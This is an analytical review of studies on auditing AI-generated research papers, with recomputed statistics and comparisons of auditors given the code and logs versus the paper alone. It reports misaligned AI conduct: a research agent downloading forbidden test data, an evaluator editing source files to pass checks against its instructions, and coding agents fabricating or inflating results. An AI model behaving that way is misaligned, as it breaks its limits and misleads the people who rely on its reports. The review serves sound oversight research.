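
The results can depend heavily on the prompt and the model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models the same astrophysics papers with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. The detailed instructions raised detection from 11.9 to 37.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 36.7 to 53.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, but made almost no difference for GPT-5.5, which went from 60.5 to 61.3 percent. Gemini's gain of about 25 points is larger than the whole gap in accuracy between the two arms in Luo and colleagues' audit.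 Prompting didn't necessarily cause that gap, since both arms had detailed rules, but a single prompt and a single model are a narrow basis for estimating its size.

The prompt for post-hoc selection bias ends by asking about data leakage, apparently because of a copying error. If the team ran the prompt as printed, both arms got the same wrong question, so the mistake would not automatically favour either one, but it could have lowered detection. An auditor might correctly see that the system chose a method by its test score, decide that this isn't leakage, and answer no. With the files, the auditor detected post-hoc selection bias in 67 percent of the projects that had it, its lowest true positive rate for any pitfall. The mistake might explain that low rate, but the flaw could also just be harder to find.

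### Recomputing the p-values

Luo and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant for all four pitfalls, with p below 10⁻⁷ after correction for multiple tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if access to the files had no effect on accuracy. Anyone can repeat their Fisher's exact test from the published accuracies.

For benchmark selection, the auditor gave 115 correct verdicts out of 200 with the paper alone and 145 out of 200 with the files. If access to the files made no difference, about 130 of the 260 correct verdicts should fall in each arm. Fisher's test adds up the probabilities of every split at least as uneven as 115 and 145, which gives 0.0023. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by four, because there were four tests, which gives about 0.009.

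The next table repeats the calculation for the other pitfalls and for all of them together.

| Pitfall | Correct with paper alone | Correct with the files | Fisher's p | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 115 of 200 | 145 of 200 | 0.0023 | 0.009 |
| Data leakage | 91 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| Metric misuse | 98 of 200 | 147 of 200 | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
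| Post-hoc selection bias | 107 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| All four combined | 411 of 800 | 592 of 800 | about 10⁻²⁰ | one test |

(The true and false positive rates for leakage imply 161 correct verdicts with the files instead of 160, which makes no practical difference.)

Only data leakage has a p-value below 10⁻⁷ by itself. The pooled p-value is also far below 10⁻⁷, so the published threshold may have come from the pooled data. All four improvements are still significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the evidence for two of them is much weaker than the paper states.

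The p-values also don't directly measure how large the improvement is. In the combined data, the improvement is 22.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 18 to 27 points if the two arms are treated as independent.

### The same projects in both arms

The two arms were probably not independent, because the auditor appears to have judged every project twice, once with the files and once without. Luo and colleagues write that they "divided" the projects into two settings, which could mean that each project went into only one arm. But if a set of 200 projects had been split in half, each arm would have had 50 flawed projects, and every true positive rate would be an even number of percent. The published rates include 47, 67, 83 and 87 percent, so each arm must have contained 100 flawed projects.

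Fisher's test ignores this pairing. It treats the 400 verdicts on benchmark selection as if they concerned 400 different projects. McNemar's test is designed for paired verdicts and uses only the projects on which the two arms differ. Let *b* be the number that the auditor got right with the paper alone and wrong with the files, and *c* the number that went the other way. If the files made no difference, each of these *b* + *c* projects would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. When *b* is smaller than *c*, the exact two-sided p-value is

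p = 2 × (probability of *b* or fewer heads in *b* + *c* tosses).

The published totals fix the difference between *b* and *c* but not their values. Correct verdicts on benchmark selection rose by 30, so *c* = *b* + 30. The auditor made 55 mistakes with the files, so *b* can't be more than 55. That leaves a wide range:

| Right to wrong with the files (*b*) | Wrong to right with the files (*c*) | Verdicts that changed | McNemar's p |
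|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 32 | 62 | 94 | 0.003 |
| 55 | 85 | 140 | 0.01 |

In the top row, access to the files corrected 30 mistakes and caused none. In the bottom row, it corrected 85 but caused 55, so the same net gain of 30 could much more easily have arisen by chance. The row with *b* = 32 is about what one would expect if the verdicts with and without the files were unrelated, and its p-value is close to that from Fisher's test.

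After correction for four tests, a paired analysis of benchmark selection could give a p-value below 10⁻⁷ only if *b* were 0 or 1. Of the 42 sound projects that the auditor wrongly flagged with the files, it would then have to have flagged at least 41 without them too. If *b* were as large as possible, the corrected p-value would be about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The combined result is much safer. McNemar's test on all 800 projects gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹³, even with the least favourable pairing that the totals allow. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the auditor doing better with the files on this collection of projects.

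Readers could calculate the real values of *b* and *c* only if the team published both verdicts for every project. Those data would also allow a paired bootstrap, the method Zubeldia and colleagues used to compare reviewing systems. To compare accuracy with and without access, an analyst would draw 200 projects at random with replacement, keep each project's two verdicts together, calculate the difference in accuracy, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the differences would show how much the result depends on which projects happened to be in the sample.

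Some verdicts may also change only because of randomness in the language model. Running the auditor several times on identical input would show how often this happens, and Litvak reran the general-purpose models three times for a similar purpose. But neither repeated runs nor resampling can make up for the lack of variety in the projects, which came from two systems working on one invented puzzle.

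## Do stronger auditing agents still need the files?

Luo and colleagues used a language model from May 2025 as their auditor. Newer auditors are often agents, which can search a folder, open the files they choose and trace a number across files. A more capable auditor might need the files less because it can spot more from the paper alone, or it might gain more from them because it is better at searching them. In two experiments from 2026, capable agents performed at about chance level or slightly worse when they lost access to the files.

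### Fifty claims, half of them altered

*DiscoveryAgent*, which a team at Stanford University and elsewhere published in November 2026, describes a research system of the same name. The system analyses data in rounds, lets a scientist choose the hypothesis for each round, and saves a detailed record that auditing agents can search. The team tested how well an auditor could use this record and those of two other systems. These were Kosmos, an AI scientist system that splits a question into parallel investigations, and a general-purpose coding agent that received the task and then a fixed number of prompts to continue. All three had worked on the same problem, sorting variable stars, whose brightness changes, into seven classes.

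The team took 50 claims from each system's final report and used Claude models to alter 25 of them to make the results look better. It did this five times for each system, choosing a different random 25 claims each time. An alteration could change a number or a sample size, inflate an effect or strengthen its interpretation. It could also misstate the method, the validation or the statistical significance, or delete a limitation. In the leaf project, an alteration might raise the score from 89.0 to 92.0 percent, or delete the disclosure that the system had picked variant 4 by its test score.

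An auditor then received the 50 claims and the system's record, and labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Only "misrepresented" counted as a flag. A program compared the flags with the list of altered claims, so no second model had to judge whether the auditor was right. The auditors ran on three related OpenAI models of different strengths: GPT-5.6 Sol (the strongest), Terra and Luna. In a control condition, they checked the same altered reports without the records.

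With DiscoveryAgent's record, Sol reached an average F1 of 0.965, or fewer than two wrong verdicts in every 50. Terra and Luna were close behind. All three auditors did worse with the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, and the drop was larger for Terra and Luna. From the reports alone, Sol's F1 was 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent's claims, 0.135 for Kosmos's and 0.315 for the coding agent's. Terra and Luna also did worse without the records, for all three systems.

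### Why the scores fell below random flagging

Sol's scores without the records are well below the 0.50 expected from flagging half the claims at random. An auditor can score that low by flagging very few claims or by choosing them worse than at random. The first explanation is much more likely, because the auditor could answer "uncertain" and that answer counted as a failure to flag. An auditor that answered "uncertain" 50 times would get an F1 of 0, although that may be the right answer when it has nothing to check the claims against.

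The F1 scores also give a good estimate of how many altered claims Sol caught. Since each set contained 25 altered claims, true positives and false negatives add up to 25, and the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2TP / (25 + TP + FP).

FP is 0 if every flag was right, and equals TP if the flags were no better than random picks. Solving for TP in each case gives a range for the number caught, and the other columns are calculated from that range. The calculation treats each average F1 as if it came from a single trial.

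| Report that Sol checked without the record | F1 | Altered claims caught, out of 25 | Claims flagged, out of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | 0.268 | 3.9 to 4.6 | 3.9 to 9.2 | 50 to 58% |
| Kosmos | 0.135 | 1.8 to 2.0 | 1.8 to 3.9 | 50 to 54% |
| Coding agent | 0.315 | 4.7 to 5.7 | 4.7 to 11.5 | 50 to 59% |

Sol caught between 7 and 23 percent of the altered claims, depending on the report. Its precision is much less certain. Nearly all of the few flags it raised might have been right, or only half.

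The 2025 auditor had to answer yes or no, and it flagged nearly half of the papers. Without the records, Sol's accuracy was probably similar or a little better, but its F1 was much lower because it withheld judgment where the older model guessed. The F1 scores alone would therefore make the newer model look worse at auditing.

Accuracy is therefore the fairer measure of what the files added. Sol's accuracy on DiscoveryAgent's claims was between 50 and 58 percent without the record and more than 96 percent with it, a gain of at least 38 points. The gain in Luo and colleagues' audit was 22.6 points.

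Some of the larger gain comes from the test, which was more favourable to the files, rather than from a better auditor. Luo and colleagues had planted leakage in the files. The Stanford team instead edited the report and left the record intact, so each altered claim either conflicted with the record or had lost a caveat that the record supported. The auditor only had to match statements to evidence, not decide whether the research was sound. If the leaf system picked variant 4 by its test score and openly reported doing so, the claim would correctly be labelled "supported", even though the method is flawed. The team also distinguishes finding errors in a record from measuring scientific correctness.

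### How the organisation of a record affects the search

Sol did worse on the records from Kosmos and the coding agent than on DiscoveryAgent's, even where those records contained the evidence it needed. DiscoveryAgent saves a separate checkpoint for every query (an instruction from its central agent to a helper). The checkpoint holds the agents' conversations, the results so far and a readable summary. The system also labels every code change with the round and query that produced it. Kosmos's record consisted of 50 bundles, each with transcripts, output files and executed notebooks (documents that combine code with its results). The coding agent left one growing folder of logs, code, data, outputs and figures.

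The team examined some of the alterations that Sol missed:

| Record | Alteration | Where the evidence was | Auditors that caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Raised coverage in the i-band, one of three colour filters, from 44.3 to 58.7 percent | In a separate output; the dataset summary only gave a pointer to it | 3 of 6 |
| Kosmos | Cut the rate of confusion between two rare star classes from 43 to 34 percent | In a notebook's output, not in the main results table | 5 of 9 |
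| Coding agent | Inflated F1 scores for rare star classes | In several summaries that mixed scores from different versions of the model | 7 of 9 |
| Coding agent | Removed a warning that the same validation data had served for both model selection and final evaluation | Across several separate experiments | 0 of 3 |

(The totals differ because each random selection altered different claims.)

An auditor can check an altered number by opening the file that contains the true value. The deleted warning left no false number to check. To notice the deletion, an auditor had to work out from several experiments that the validation data had been used twice, then see that the report didn't mention it. Every reviewer in Litvak's test also missed omissions, but those reviewers had papers without any files. Here, the coding agent's record contained the evidence, and all three auditors still missed it.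 This is only one alteration, but it suggests that omissions may remain hard to find even with full access.

A well-organised record plausibly makes auditing easier, but the evidence comes from the team that designed the test and built the highest-scoring system. The three systems also wrote different reports, so some sets of claims might have been harder to check. The team therefore asked language models to rate the difficulty of each alteration without telling them which system it came from. Among alterations of similar difficulty, auditors still caught a larger share of those made to DiscoveryAgent's claims.

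That check leaves other explanations open. The experiment used one star-classification project from each system, so it can't separate the effect of a record's format from that of its length or the clarity of the run. The scoring also treated every unaltered claim as true, so if Kosmos's original report contained a mistake, an auditor who flagged it would have been given a false alarm. A cleaner test would store a single run in two formats and give the same auditor the same altered claims with each. The team did not comprehensively test DiscoveryAgent's components separately, citing the cost, so it's unclear which features of the record helped.

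DiscoveryAgent's record also helped expose a flaw that nobody had planted, in a project where the system had to predict how mutations affect proteins. An auditing agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data, which the instructions had forbidden, and identified the round in which it happened. The team tightened the restrictions and resumed the research from the checkpoint before the download. Later audits found no further access to the test data. With only the final paper, the team might have suspected the score, but could not have located the download or known how much of the work to discard.

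### Removing the code, or only the ability to run it

The Stanford team's auditor could read the files but not rerun the research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested an evaluator that could do both. Their system, MechEvalAgent, uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers.

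The team assembled 30 research projects. An AI agent had produced 20 of them: ten attempts to replicate published work and ten investigations of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers had written the other ten. The team planted no errors, so the evaluator had to find flaws that were already there.

MechEvalAgent worked through a checklist of pass-or-fail items in three groups:

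- Coherence covers whether the conclusions match the results and whether the code follows the plan.
- Reproducibility covers whether the code runs and whether a fresh session of the agent, without the report, gets results within 5 percent of the original ones.
- Generalizability covers whether the findings hold for at least one other model or new example, and whether a new method works on a similar task.

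It evaluated each project three times, and one fail in the three runs was enough to fail an item.

Three human experts, who co-wrote the study, applied the same checklist. Each project went to one expert, who spent an average of 2.2 hours assessing it and trying to reproduce it. With full access, MechEvalAgent gave the same verdict as that expert on more than 80 percent of checklist items.

The team then tested two restricted versions of the evaluator. The "Doc-Only" version received only the final report. The "No-Execution" version also received the plan, code and explanatory walkthrough but could not run anything. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45 percent on average.

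That agreement rate is lower than a coin toss would achieve, and an evaluator that passed every item would do better still. The full evaluator passed about 76 percent of the items and disagreed with the experts on about 18 percent, so the experts must have passed at least about 58 percent, and always answering "pass" would have matched them at least that often. The comparison is rough because the restricted versions did not assess every item. The restricted evaluators did so badly because they marked too many items as failing, especially those about replication and generalizability.

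Lack of evidence therefore had opposite effects in the two experiments. Sol could answer "uncertain" and flagged very little, whereas the restricted versions of MechEvalAgent had to choose between pass and fail and often failed work they couldn't verify. The number of flaws an auditor reports from a paper alone depends heavily on which answers it is allowed to give.

The design of the comparison caused some of the fall in agreement. One checklist item is whether the code runs without error, which the experts had tested but which usually can't be determined from a report. The No-Execution version also skipped the coherence items, because even the full evaluator answers those without running anything. Its result therefore covers only the items where running code was most likely to help, and provides little evidence about the value of reading the files. Sol did very well by reading alone because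 its task was to compare claims with stored results, while many of MechEvalAgent's items were about whether those results could be reproduced.

Running the code helped uncover a problem in one of the AI-generated projects. The project studied how a language model completes acronyms, and its report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for the proposed mechanism. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the analysis, and the discrepancy appeared in all three evaluations. Bai and colleagues traced it to a line of code that used only the first 20 examples, a restriction the research agent had not disclosed. Anyone reading the code could have found that line, but the different result gave Bai and colleagues a reason to look for it. The human expert had found no problem with the project.

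Reading the code could also clear a project of suspicion. In a study of how models represent uncertainty, the human reviewer criticised the research agent for switching to a different model, GPT-2 Medium, without justification. The code switched to it only if the first model failed to load.

Overall, MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts identified and reported 51 more. Those 51 are best treated as possible failures, because some reflect the scoring rule or differences in interpretation. When the team required two fails out of three instead of one, agreement with the experts rose to 89.4 percent. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on whether a block of code was redundant only 30 to 40 percent of the time, mainly because MechEvalAgent flagged copied code that the experts accepted. The experts rated its explanations above 4.7 out of 5, but they were assessing their own system.

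Giving an auditor the files also creates a risk that it will edit them, which a manuscript-only audit avoids. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The team then restricted its access to the files and used version control to detect changes. The auditor in the Stanford experiment worked in a read-only environment, which prevents such edits.

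*ReproRepo* (2026) reverses the usual comparison by keeping the code and removing the paper. GPT-5.5 looked for obstacles to reproducing papers from a 2026 machine learning conference, first with the code alone and then with the paper as well. Adding the paper raised the match rates by 1 to 9 percentage points, depending on the measure. Most of the useful evidence for this kind of audit was already in the code. The paper mattered more in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's experiment because their auditors were looking for differences between the paper and the code.

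### A verifier that did well without the trajectory

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on personal-assistant tasks. On questions about how an agent had worked, Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.90 without seeing the agent's trajectory. Sauron, the team's own verifier, could search the trajectory and reached 0.97.

Gandalf still had the final state of the agent's working environment, including any files the agent had saved, and many actions leave evidence there. It did much worse when the team injected faults, many of which were visible only in the trajectory. Without the trajectory, Gandalf flagged 52 percent of the faulty cases and 43 percent of the matching sound ones. With it, Gandalf flagged 74 percent of the faulty cases and 7 percent of the sound ones.

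Even then, Gandalf flagged more sound cases than faulty ones when the fault to detect was a conflict between the agent's claims and the final state. Sauron, which checks each piece of evidence against its source before using it, did far better on those cases. But when Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of Sauron one at a time, its F1 fell by only 0.03 without those checks, compared with 0.15 without the trajectory.

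## Do human reviewers find more when they can question the full record?

Nearly all the auditors so far have been language models, but people still decide which papers a journal or conference publishes. A person can't read hundreds of log files in an hour, but might not need to if an agent can search them. *DiscoveryAgent* tested this on a small scale. Eight machine learning researchers had an hour to find deliberate errors in the same AI-generated paper, and four of them could also question an auditing agent with access to the full record.

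### Thirty-six errors and one hour

The paper came from the DiscoveryAgent system's project on protein mutations. The team took the project's record after five rounds of research and had audit agents write it up in the style of an academic paper. Language models then proposed ways to misrepresent what the code and logs showed, and rated each one as easy, medium or hard to find. Three passes of 25 gave 75 candidates. The team dropped the easy ones, most of which were large, obvious changes. From the rest, they removed by hand any duplicates and any errors that nobody was likely to find in the time available, such as a number changed by less than its error bar. A language model wrote the remaining 36 into the paper.

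The team randomly split the eight participants into two groups of four. The methods section gives no details of where the team recruited them or whether any had worked on proteins. Both groups had the paper and the code. The "Code" group could search the code by keyword but was told not to use chatbots, coding agents or AI-enabled editors. The "Audit" group also had the system's saved checkpoints and an auditing agent that could read all the files but not change them. Participants timed themselves and wrote up each problem as they would in a conference review, with its location and an explanation.

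GPT-5.6 Sol then compared the 54 findings with the list of 36 errors, without being told who wrote each finding or which group the writer was in. A finding counted as a match only if it identified the specific claim the team had altered. Five runs of the comparison gave the same matches for 53 of the 54 findings, and the team settled two doubtful cases by hand.

| | Code group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|
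| Record available | Paper and code | Paper, code and checkpoints |
| AI help | None allowed | Read-only auditing agent |
| Findings, total | 21 | 33 |
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) |
| Findings that matched none | 20 | 19 |
| Planted errors recovered per person, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The two groups reported almost the same number of findings that matched nothing on the list, so the Audit group's whole lead came from planted errors. The unmatched findings may still be valid, because the AI-written paper may well have contained errors of its own, and a conference-style review can include fair criticisms unrelated to the altered claims. Most of the unmatched reports that Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked were real. This study had no similar check, so its results don't show whether the agent changed the rate of false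 alarms.

In the sessions, participants used the agent in different ways. One disputed a statistical inconsistency the agent had flagged, pointing to evidence in a figure, and the agent withdrew the claim. Another asked it to audit the methods, and it found that the numerical precision stated in the paper differed from that in the code. That participant included the discrepancy in the review.

### Where "14x" comes from

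The abstract reports "14x more valid errors", which is 3.50 divided by 0.25. An error counted as valid if it was on the list of 36. The shares of findings that matched the list were 42.4 and 4.8 percent, a ratio of about nine. This ratio is lower because the Audit group also reported more findings overall.

Both ratios depend on a single match in the Code group. A second match would have halved the ratio of 14, and with no matches it would have been undefined. The difference of 3.25 errors per person is a steadier measure. Even the Audit group found less than a tenth of the planted errors on average, though finding all 36 in an hour would have required finding one every 100 seconds.

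With only eight people, chance is also hard to rule out. If the agent and checkpoints made no difference, each person would have recovered the same number of errors in either group, and the gap would depend only on the random split. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four (8! / (4! × 4!)). The two-sided p-value of an exact test is the share of those splits that would produce a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. At least two always would, the actual split and the same split with the groups swapped, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/70, or about 0.03, however large the effect.

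The group averages don't guarantee that minimum. One person in the Code group must have recovered one error and the other three none, while the Audit group's four counts add up to 14. If everyone in the Audit group recovered at least two errors, p would be 0.03. If one of them recovered only one and the others at least two each, p would be 4/70, or 0.06. If that person recovered none, p would be 10/70, or 0.14.

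The team randomised people, and each reviewer's findings depend on that reviewer's skill and habits, so the 54 findings are not independent. Treating them as separate trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Fisher's exact test on 14 of 33 against 1 of 21 then gives a p-value of about 0.004.

Random assignment also can't reliably balance groups this small. If two of the eight participants had been much better reviewers than the rest, the chance of both landing in the same group would have been 3 in 7. The team calls the study preliminary. The direction of the result is believable, since auditing agents did well with the same kind of record in the team's other experiment, but the size of the effect could be very different in a larger group.

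### An assistant and a larger record

The Audit group had more files than the Code group and an AI agent to read them, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. Some or all of the gain might have come from using the agent on the code, which both groups had. Separating the effects would require two more groups, one using an agent with only the paper and code, and one reading the checkpoints without an agent.

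The study also doesn't measure how much artifacts help human reviewers, because nobody reviewed the paper without them. The four researchers in the Code group had an hour each and found one planted error between them, so supplying code doesn't ensure that an unaided reviewer will find much in it. A manuscript-only group might have done just as badly, or slightly better if its members had spent the hour reading the paper more closely.

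The choice of errors probably widened the gap. The team dropped the easy errors, which a careful reader was most likely to catch without help. Some of the remaining errors may also have contradicted only the logs, which the Code group did not have. The requirement to name the exact altered claim also favors an agent that compares sentences in the paper with values in the files. A person who wrote that the ablation results looked doubtful could have suspected the right results and still scored nothing.

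AI help doesn't always improve error detection, even when people are checking code. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had 288 researchers in 103 teams reproduce published social science results and look for coding errors. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to it. In the January 2025 version of the study, the human-only teams found significantly more major errors than the AI-assisted teams, which found 0.4 more per team than the ChatGPT-led teams.

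This experiment was much larger, but it used models from 2024 or earlier and papers by human researchers. An agent that can search a project's files and cite the relevant line is a different tool from the ChatGPT of that time. The result is still a reason not to assume that just any AI assistant would have produced the Audit group's lead.

Ding and colleagues seldom found public execution traces, so few outside reviewers could work as the Audit group did. Outside reviewers will more often be in the Code group's position, perhaps with a coding agent of their own.

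### Whether reviewers open the code

Reviewers who receive code may never look at it. Some indirect evidence comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of 82 human-written papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of these papers, 74 percent came with source code. The AI reviewers were agents that could open the submitted files. The scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms and could add comments.

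Of the 132 comments that praised something specific about the AI reviews, 28 were about reading the code. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had looked at the code, and said doing so regularly would take too much time. Another wrote, "I check the code only if I am very suspicious about the results". An AI reviewer also found a problem in the raw code that cast doubt on whether a supposedly wireless device had sent its data wirelessly, and a third scientist said a human reviewer would not have opened the code to find it.

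The amount of code helps explain the reluctance. The median paper in the set had 18 code files, and one had 8,285. But some discrepancies were simple once someone had found the right file. One manuscript described 1,000 random rounds of cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the data for testing), while the script ran 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region. Like the system in the leaf project, the code in another project chose between models by their test scores, although it had a validation set.

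The scientists checked these criticisms unevenly. For one paper, a scientist used Claude to check all four code-based criticisms they commented on, and said they hadn't gone through the code by hand for one of them. Another thought an AI reviewer was probably right but had not read all of the code. A third agreed that a comparison looked unfair without examining the code. If people use one language model to confirm what another has found, the human verdict adds less independent evidence than it seems to. The DiscoveryAgent participant who argued with the agent over a figure did something more useful.

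We can't tell from these comments how often reviewers in general open code. Kim and colleagues did not ask that question, and the scientists could comment on whatever they liked. The 28 comments concern only 15 papers, and several repeat the same remark about different AI reviewers. AI-generated papers might also make reviewers more suspicious, and so more willing to look at the code.

Human reviewers may miss problems even when they can open the files. In the study by Bai and colleagues, MechEvalAgent reported possible failures that the human experts had not, although the experts had also worked with the code.

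### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have given people the same AI-generated paper with and without its artifacts. Luo and colleagues varied access in this way, but their auditor was a language model. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (Chen, 2026) comes closest for human reviewers, but it is a proposal and concerns computational research by human authors.

Under this proposal, authors would submit code, data, experiment scripts and a short list of claims instead of a polished manuscript. An AI system controlled by the journal or conference would rerun the experiments and give reviewers a plain paper-style summary, a code audit and a table linking each claim to its evidence. In Chen's invented example, a network scheduling program reduces delays on artificial traffic. The table limits that claim to artificial traffic and marks a further claim about real 5G networks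 as unsupported, because the authors supplied no evidence.

To test the idea, Chen suggests assigning some reviewers to traditional manuscripts and others to the generated packages. The study would measure:

- how long each review takes;
- how many criticisms cite evidence;
- how many unsupported claims the reviewers detect;
- how confident they are;
- how far they agree with experts who have examined the files.

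The expert judgments could come from a benchmark that Chen also proposes, in which specialists work out what each project's code supports and the experimenters plant defects in some copies. The reviewers' scores would also need to include a false accusation rate, which Chen uses only when scoring the AI system's defect detection. A package could lead reviewers to make more criticisms, and to feel more confident about them, without making those criticisms more accurate.

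The two-group version would also change several things at once, since reviewers with a package would get different text, the results of a rerun and the AI system's verdict on each claim. Chen's wider list of baselines is more useful here because it includes manuscript-only review and artifact evaluation without AI. If both groups read the authors' manuscript, comparing them would show what the files add for reviewers working without AI. Giving the second group an AI assistant would then show what the assistant adds, which the DiscoveryAgent study could not show.

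A version for AI-generated papers would also need to include the original logs and trajectory. The package Chen defines contains the materials for rerunning the experiments, but not the record of the runs that led to the paper. In the leaf project, a rerun of variant 4 could confirm the 89.0 percent without revealing the other four variants.

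## Do whole papers score lower once reviewers see the files?

The experiments so far mostly counted errors, many of them planted, but a conference also has to judge how good each paper is as a whole. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a team at Cornell University collected two sets of AI reviews for 117 agent-written papers with no planted flaws. One set came from a reviewer that read only the manuscript, and the other came from reviewers that could also open the files. Average scores were lower in the set with the files, but the two sets also differed in many other ways, so access may explain only part of the drop.

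### Three agents, 13 topics, 117 papers

The study, ResearchArena, appeared in May 2026 and used three general-purpose coding agents: Claude Code running Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code running K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 39 papers per agent. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the papers, with only short guidelines that forbade fabricating results.

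The manuscript-only scores came from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR), an online tool that Jiang and Ng describe in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. SAR takes a PDF, searches for related work and rates the paper on seven qualities, such as originality and the soundness of the experiments. A formula combines the ratings into one score. Jiang and Ng fitted the formula to the human scores of 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. On 147 other submissions, the correlation between SAR's scores and a human reviewer's was 0.42, about the same as between two human reviewers' scores (0.41).

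For the reviews with files, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each reviewed all 117 papers, including their own. They had read-only access to the code, logs and results, and were told to compare every number in a paper's tables with the result files. The team averaged the three scores for each paper.

| Average score, from 0 to 10 | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
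| SAR, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Three-agent panel, with the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Drop | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to less than 0.1. The panel gave no paper an average score above 6.0, and its instructions set the acceptance threshold at 8.

Claude Code's papers had looked as good as human work when judged from the manuscripts alone. The team ran SAR on 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025 and estimated that the average submission would score 5.42. But SAR's scores differed little between the papers the conference had accepted (5.59) and those it had rejected (5.34), while the conference's own reviewers had given those groups 6.54 and 5.02.

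SAR's written recommendations were less favourable than its scores. The team read every review and labelled it as favouring acceptance or rejection, sometimes based on its tone. The reviews favoured accepting 76 percent of the accepted human papers, 52 percent of the rejected ones, 41 percent of Claude Code's papers, 13 percent of Codex's and 5 percent of Kimi Code's. So reviews written without the files already showed some of the gap between the agents' papers and human papers.

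### How often the papers disagreed with their files

Two of the researchers jointly examined each paper, its files and all its AI reviews. They concentrated on integrity because they could check it objectively: a number either matches the result file or it doesn't. They recorded two kinds of mismatch:

- A results mismatch means that numbers in the paper differ from those in the result files, logs or other outputs.
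- A setting mismatch means that the paper describes components missing from the code, or settings that differ from the ones the program used.

The headline mismatch rates of 31 percent for Claude Code, 5 percent for Codex and 77 percent for Kimi Code count only papers with both kinds of mismatch, according to the project page for *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. The page lists papers with only one kind separately, and including them raises the rates considerably.

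| Papers with a mismatch, out of 39 | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results and settings | 12 (31%) | 2 (5%) | 30 (77%) |
| Results only | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Settings only | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Any mismatch | 28 (72%) | 5 (13%) | 39 (100%) |

The mismatches varied in seriousness. In a paper on compilers, Claude Code claimed to have tested 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. For a computer vision paper, Kimi Code wrote target results directly into the code, then generated the "runs" by sampling random values around them. Codex had far fewer mismatches, which the team attributes partly to its cautious habit of running small experiments and describing them as pilots. This left less to invent but also gave weaker evidence.

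The researchers also found what they call fake references in 36 percent of Claude Code's papers, 8 percent of Codex's and 72 percent of Kimi Code's, but most of the problems were wrong author names or venues for works that exist.

These labels are probably the best evidence in the study, because the researchers compared the papers directly with the files. They are less useful for testing the panel, because the researchers could see its reviews and may have overlooked mismatches the panel missed. The two researchers also worked together on each paper, so we don't know how often they would have agreed independently.

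### The drop depends on who reviews

The panel averages hide large disagreements among its three members. The next table separates their scores.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Claude Code, with the files | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex, with the files | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code, with the files | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

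Kimi Code had access to the files and still scored every group of papers about 0.8 points higher than SAR did. If all three reviewers on the panel had been Kimi Code, the study would have found that scores rise when reviewers can see the files.

Claude Code's lead disappears only because of Codex's scores. The other two panel members still scored Claude Code's papers 0.5 to 0.6 points higher than Codex's, almost exactly SAR's margin, while Codex scored its own papers a full point higher. Codex may have audited well, since its papers had the fewest mismatches and the team found that it flagged the most fabricated results. It may also have favoured its own style of research. Kimi Code had no papers in this comparison and kept Claude Code ahead, but it isn't a good tiebreaker because it checked the files the most superficially and sometimes raised false alarms.

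Reviewers who have access to the files may not act on what they contain. Under the instructions, any number that didn't match the result files meant automatic rejection, with a score of 4 or less. Yet the compiler paper with the inflated benchmark count averaged 5.33, only 0.27 below SAR's score, so at least one of the three reviewers must have given it 6 or more. By contrast, all three gave 0 to a Kimi Code paper on privacy that SAR had scored at 5.30.

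### What else differed between the two kinds of review

SAR and the panel used different models, numbers of reviewers, instructions and scales. SAR's formula produces scores such as 5.2 and ties them to past human scores. Panel members could give only even numbers, so a reviewer who thought a paper deserved a 5 had to choose between 4 and 6. The study reports no panel scores for human papers, so readers can't tell whether the panel was harsh on agents' papers in particular or on papers in general.

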